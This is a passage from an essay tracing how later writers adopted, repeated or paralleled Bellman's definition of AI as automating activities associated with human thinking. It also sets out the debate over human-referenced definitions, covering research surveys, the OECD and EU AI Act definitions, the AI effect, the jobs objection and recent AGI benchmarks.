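Bellman had already noticed that many control processes have no agreed score to maximise, and he returned to the point in his autobiography. In a passage that Dreyfus reprints, he wrote of society's problems that "we don't even know how to make our objectives reasonably precise". He was explaining why mathematicians and their computers had not solved those problems, whereas Russell and Norvig worry about machines that optimise an imprecise objective anyway.

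## How later writers used the definition and argued over defining AI by human thinking

Later writers have used Bellman's words, or similar ones, in three ways that are easy to confuse. A few adopt his phrase as their own definition of AI. Others repeat it from Russell and Norvig's chart, usually with the other seven quotations. Still others define AI in similar terms without mentioning him. Only the first use is good evidence that his wording shaped someone's work, and examples of it are hard to find.

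### Adopting the phrase

Dellermann and colleagues are the clearest example, because they use the phrase to give their own definition of AI. They wrote "systems that perform" where Russell and Norvig had "[The automation of]", which suits their subject, hybrid intelligence. They use that term for combining people and machines so that the two get better results together than either could alone and keep learning from each other. Dividing work this way requires a system that can do part of it.

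Their argument depends on people and machines having different strengths. People cope well with unusual cases and can draw on intuition and empathy, while machines are better at weighing many factors consistently and finding patterns in large amounts of data. The argument doesn't require Bellman's definition, and they could have opened with Kurzweil's, which they quote a few lines later, without changing the rest of the article.

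The lead author, Dominik Dellermann, reused the article's passage containing the phrase in his doctoral thesis, *Accelerating Entrepreneurial Decision-Making Through Hybrid Intelligence*, changing "we associate" to "I associate". The article and the thesis therefore count as one adoption.

### Repeating the chart

Li (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, says he is quoting the definitions from Russell and Norvig. He keeps the brackets around "The automation of" but cites only "(Bellman, 1978)" after the quotation, so a reader who skips his introductory sentence could think he had consulted Bellman's book. He also turns the textbook's four groups of definitions into four numbered definitions. Bellman's phrase becomes half of "Definition 2", which Li says follows the cognitive modelling approach. This ties Bellman to that approach even more closely than the textbook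 did.

Where Li quotes the phrase in his survey, he doesn't connect it with Bellman's mathematics. This is odd because reinforcement learning draws heavily on that mathematics, and the same chapter has a section on dynamic programming a few pages later.

The examples from 2025 and 2026 are repetitions too. Zemčík (2025), in *A Brief History of Definitions of Artificial Intelligence*, copies all eight quotations from the textbook's 2003 edition. He divides the history of AI into seasons and puts the quotations in its "autumn", under a heading dated 1995, as examples of how researchers redescribed AI in the 1990s in terms of rational agents. That date and theme come from the textbook, since Bellman wrote his phrase in 1978 and it doesn't mention agents.

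Course slides from the University of Basel for spring 2026 use Bellman's definition to illustrate "thinking like humans". The slides omit the ellipsis after "learning", so students can't see that Russell and Norvig cut the quotation short.

Writers who rely on the fourth edition don't get the phrase from it. *Trustworthy, responsible, ethical AI in manufacturing and supply chains* (Brintrup, Baryannis and colleagues, 2023) cites that edition for the four approaches but quotes none of the old definitions. It adopts a definition that requires a system to decide for itself how to achieve its objectives and to be able to deal with a partly unknown environment. One article is weak evidence, but we would expect this if the phrase spread mainly through the chart.

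### Similar wording without Bellman

In April 2023, the consulting firm McKinsey published an explainer, *What Is AI?*, that defines AI as a machine's ability to perform "the cognitive functions we usually associate with human minds". *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) has almost the same wording and includes perceiving, reasoning, learning and solving problems among its examples.

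A definition proposed at Fresno State, a university in California, is even closer to Bellman's wording. It refers to "cognitive functions and activities that we associate with human minds", and its list includes all three of Bellman's examples. The proposal credits the definition to a 2019 publication by Rai and colleagues, and its link leads to an entry in another article's bibliography. The university may therefore have taken the wording second-hand, though anyone searching for Bellman's wording could easily count this as a use of it.

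The wording could still have come from Bellman indirectly, without acknowledgement, since the textbook had been in print for decades. It could just as easily have arisen independently, because "associate with" is ordinary English and the abilities are standard ones. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on game-playing programs whose text seems to be several years older than its date, lists learning and problem solving among the elements of most psychologists' definitions of intelligence. It defines AI as machines showing behaviour "for which humans need intelligence", which is closer to Minsky's definition than to Bellman's.

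In *AI*, a chapter for a handbook on AI, religion and ethics, Segessenmann and Stadelmann (2026) propose defining AI as "the simulation of behaviour usually associated with human intelligence". They call this definition cautious, and they think that rival definitions reflect differences in philosophical assumptions more than disagreement over evidence. The word "simulation" lets them avoid saying that the machine is intelligent. Bellman's phrase also avoids the question, by referring only to activities. A program that finds the shortest route has really found it, whether or not it has a mind, so by saying "simulation" they may concede more than they need to.

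### Who prefers human-referenced definitions

Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, used Russell and Norvig's four approaches to sort and compare definitions of AI from researchers and policy documents. They surveyed AI researchers in May and July 2019, recruiting them through mailing lists. In the first survey, 18 of the 98 researchers answered an optional request to write a definition. Two coders put 72% of these definitions under one of the two rational approaches. In the second survey, 86 researchers picked the best of four sample definitions and said which type they considered most important. The rational types received 65% of the choices on one question and 66% on the other.

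To study how policy documents define AI, the team analysed 40 English-language documents from an inventory of AI ethics guidelines. Governments, companies and non-governmental organisations had published them between 2017 and 2019. Fifteen made recommendations about AI without defining it. Of the definitions in the rest, 57% compared AI with human thought or behaviour. The word "human" appeared in 62% of the policy definitions, compared with 28% of the researchers' definitions.

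The 18 written definitions are weak evidence, especially because the two coders initially agreed on only 56% of them. The four approaches seem to be as hard to apply to new definitions as to the eight in the chart. The second survey is more convincing because the researchers chose for themselves. About a third of them still preferred a human-referenced type. These figures date from 2019, before chatbots were in everyday use, and researchers might answer differently now.

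Krafft and colleagues also cite a 2003 analysis by Latanya Sweeney, who sorted 996 works from the textbook's bibliography and placed 987 of them under thinking or acting rationally. Russell and Norvig favour rational agents, though, so their bibliography probably leans toward such work.

The public's idea of AI may be closer to Bellman's. Krafft and colleagues report a British survey in which 622 people described AI, and 261 of them mentioned computers performing tasks like "decision making", "learning" or "thinking". Probably few of them had read Bellman's book, so his list may simply match how people talk about AI.

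The authors worried that definitions comparing machines with humans would draw attention to hypothetical machines and away from technology already in use, such as automated licence plate readers. In the first survey, 80% of the researchers agreed at least somewhat that these readers are AI, but in earlier research government employees had not classed them as AI. Bellman's phrase would not have helped those employees much, because few people think that reading a licence plate takes much thought. The concern about hypothetical machines is now dated, because computers can converse and write programs, so a definition based on human abilities covers much technology already in use.

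### Legal definitions

Krafft and colleagues recommended a definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". People supply the objectives, as in Russell and Norvig's standard model, but the definition doesn't require comparing the machine with people.

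The European Union's AI Act (2024) has a similar definition. Article 3 describes a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Its objectives can be explicit or implicit, and the definition no longer requires people to have set them. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 divide this definition into seven elements, none of which is a comparison with human thinking. People matter to the autonomy element only because an autonomous system can operate with less involvement from them.

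The two kinds of definition differ on chess programs. A chess program fits Bellman's phrase, but the Commission's guidelines exclude classical heuristic systems from the definition, and one of their examples is a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by fixed rules. The optimiser that found the cheapest route would probably be excluded too, since it doesn't learn from data.

### The case for comparing machines with people

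The best argument for defining AI by human thinking is that people understand the definition. A reader with no technical training can name activities that involve thinking, but would struggle to say whether a system "infers" its outputs. The definition also names abilities people already care about. They want to know when a machine makes decisions that used to need a person's judgement, whatever method it uses.

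In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang accepts part of this argument, although he rejects definitions that are too centred on people. He points out that the concept of intelligence began as a description of human beings, so a definition that didn't fit an ordinary person would be about something else. This is the first of four tests he takes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, which require a working definition to be similar to common usage, exact, fruitful for research and simple.

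Bellman's phrase does well on similarity and simplicity but badly on exactness, because it relies on "thinking", one of Wang's examples of a vague concept that should not be used to define intelligence. Its fruitfulness is mixed. Wang observes that most AI textbooks have chapters on separate mental functions, such as reasoning, learning and planning, so a list like Bellman's gives researchers topics to work on. But researchers who study these functions separately make different assumptions about them and then have trouble combining the results into one system.

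Wang's own definition of intelligence is "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". It doesn't mention people, and it excludes the route optimiser, which has a complete map and plenty of time. It would also exclude much of what researchers call AI. Wang anticipates this by distinguishing a dictionary definition, which records how people use a word, from a working definition, which sets a goal for research. Bellman's phrase "we associate" reads more like part of a dictionary definition.

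### Objections and replies

Critics of defining AI by human thinking complain that the field's boundary moves. Wang argues that if AI means solving problems that only a human mind can solve, then every success removes a problem from the field, which researchers call the AI effect. Zemčík considers Minsky's definition too narrow for legislation on similar grounds, since many AI systems now do tasks that no longer require human intelligence.

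This objection also applies to Bellman's phrase, though less strongly, since most people still associate chess with thinking. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) quotes a 1948 report in which Turing noted that whether we regard something as intelligent depends partly on "our own state of mind and training". One person might consider a machine intelligent while another, who had worked out its rules, would not. Bellman's "we associate" also depends on the observer, since "we" includes both people.

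Gonçalves regards the movement as an advantage. He credits the early definition by McCarthy, Minsky and others with holding the field together while its techniques and tasks changed. Under that definition, a machine is intelligent if it behaves in ways we would call intelligent in a person. *A.I. go by many names* (2024) goes further by including "dynamic expectations" in its proposed definition, along with technical functions and human purpose. These replies are persuasive for a field of research, which can tolerate a vague boundary for decades, but they don't help a company that has to know this year whether a law applies to its software.

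Another objection is that defining AI by human thinking makes human limits the standard. Wang, like Russell and Norvig, uses the example of flight, arguing that engineers who insisted on flying as birds do would reject good designs. *Learning to Play* describes the first Loebner Prize, a public contest modelled on the Turing test and held in 1991, in which the winning program misled interrogators partly by imitating human typing errors. According to Gonçalves, such programs owe more to Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, than to Turing, who wanted a machine to acquire human fallibility through learning and called rigging the process "a gross form of cheating".

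*A brief history of AI* lists the "thinking humanly" approach as one of three causes of the first AI winter, the period of reduced funding that began in the 1970s. Its reason is that early researchers copied how people did a task instead of analysing the task itself. Both this claim and the typing errors count against imitating people, but not against Bellman's phrase, which doesn't require imitation.

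The most political objection is about jobs. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson criticised the goal of imitating people, because machines that can substitute for workers weaken their bargaining position. In a passage that Gonçalves quotes, Brynjolfsson warned that workers would become "increasingly dependent on those who control the technology". He preferred machines that augment people by helping them do more. Some definitions point towards substitution. Wang cites Nilsson's proposed "employment test", which would measure progress towards human-level AI by the share of human jobs that machines can do acceptably.

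Gonçalves replies that the distinction between augmentation and substitution is vague. A nineteenth-century knitting frame augmented the worker who operated it but put several others out of work. In an Amazon warehouse, he says, it's unclear whether the machines augment the workers or the workers augment the machines. He would rather question an economic system that concentrates the wealth from automation than blame Turing's 1950 test.

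Changing the definition probably wouldn't protect many jobs. A dispatcher who plans delivery routes can lose the work to a program that computes the cheapest route as easily as to one that imitates dispatchers. Dellermann and colleagues started from Bellman's phrase, which defines AI by reference to human thinking, yet they proposed that people and machines work together. Brynjolfsson's concern applies more to what companies choose to build, which a definition can encourage but doesn't determine.

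### Two recent examples

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists developed from test results, to divide cognition into ten equally weighted areas, including reasoning, memory and perception. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both were particularly weak at long-term memory storage.

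Like Bellman's definition, this one starts from a list of abilities found in people. But it comes from psychological testing, and is much closer to Newell's 1973 proposal to judge machines by tests of mental ability. Fixed tests also deal with the moving boundary, since a task still counts toward the score after machines master it. However, they cap the score for each ability at the human standard, so a model that is far better than any person at mathematics still gets only 10% for it.

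Even with a precise measure of human-level ability, researchers can disagree about whether to aim for it. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (February 2025) argues that they should not. The paper includes a 1997 definition by Mark Gubrud that was explicitly about substituting for humans, since it called for systems usable in industrial or military operations "where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed".

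OpenAI has set a similar goal for one occupation. In October 2025 it announced that it wanted an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it said that it had met the intern goal and was still aiming to meet the researcher goal by the original date. Research consists largely of decision-making, problem solving and learning, so the goal closely fits the textbook's version of Bellman's phrase, including the bracketed "automation". There is no evidence that OpenAI took the wording from him, and "automated researcher" is an obvious name for a machine that does research. Like Bellman's phrase, the name doesn't specify how the machine should work.
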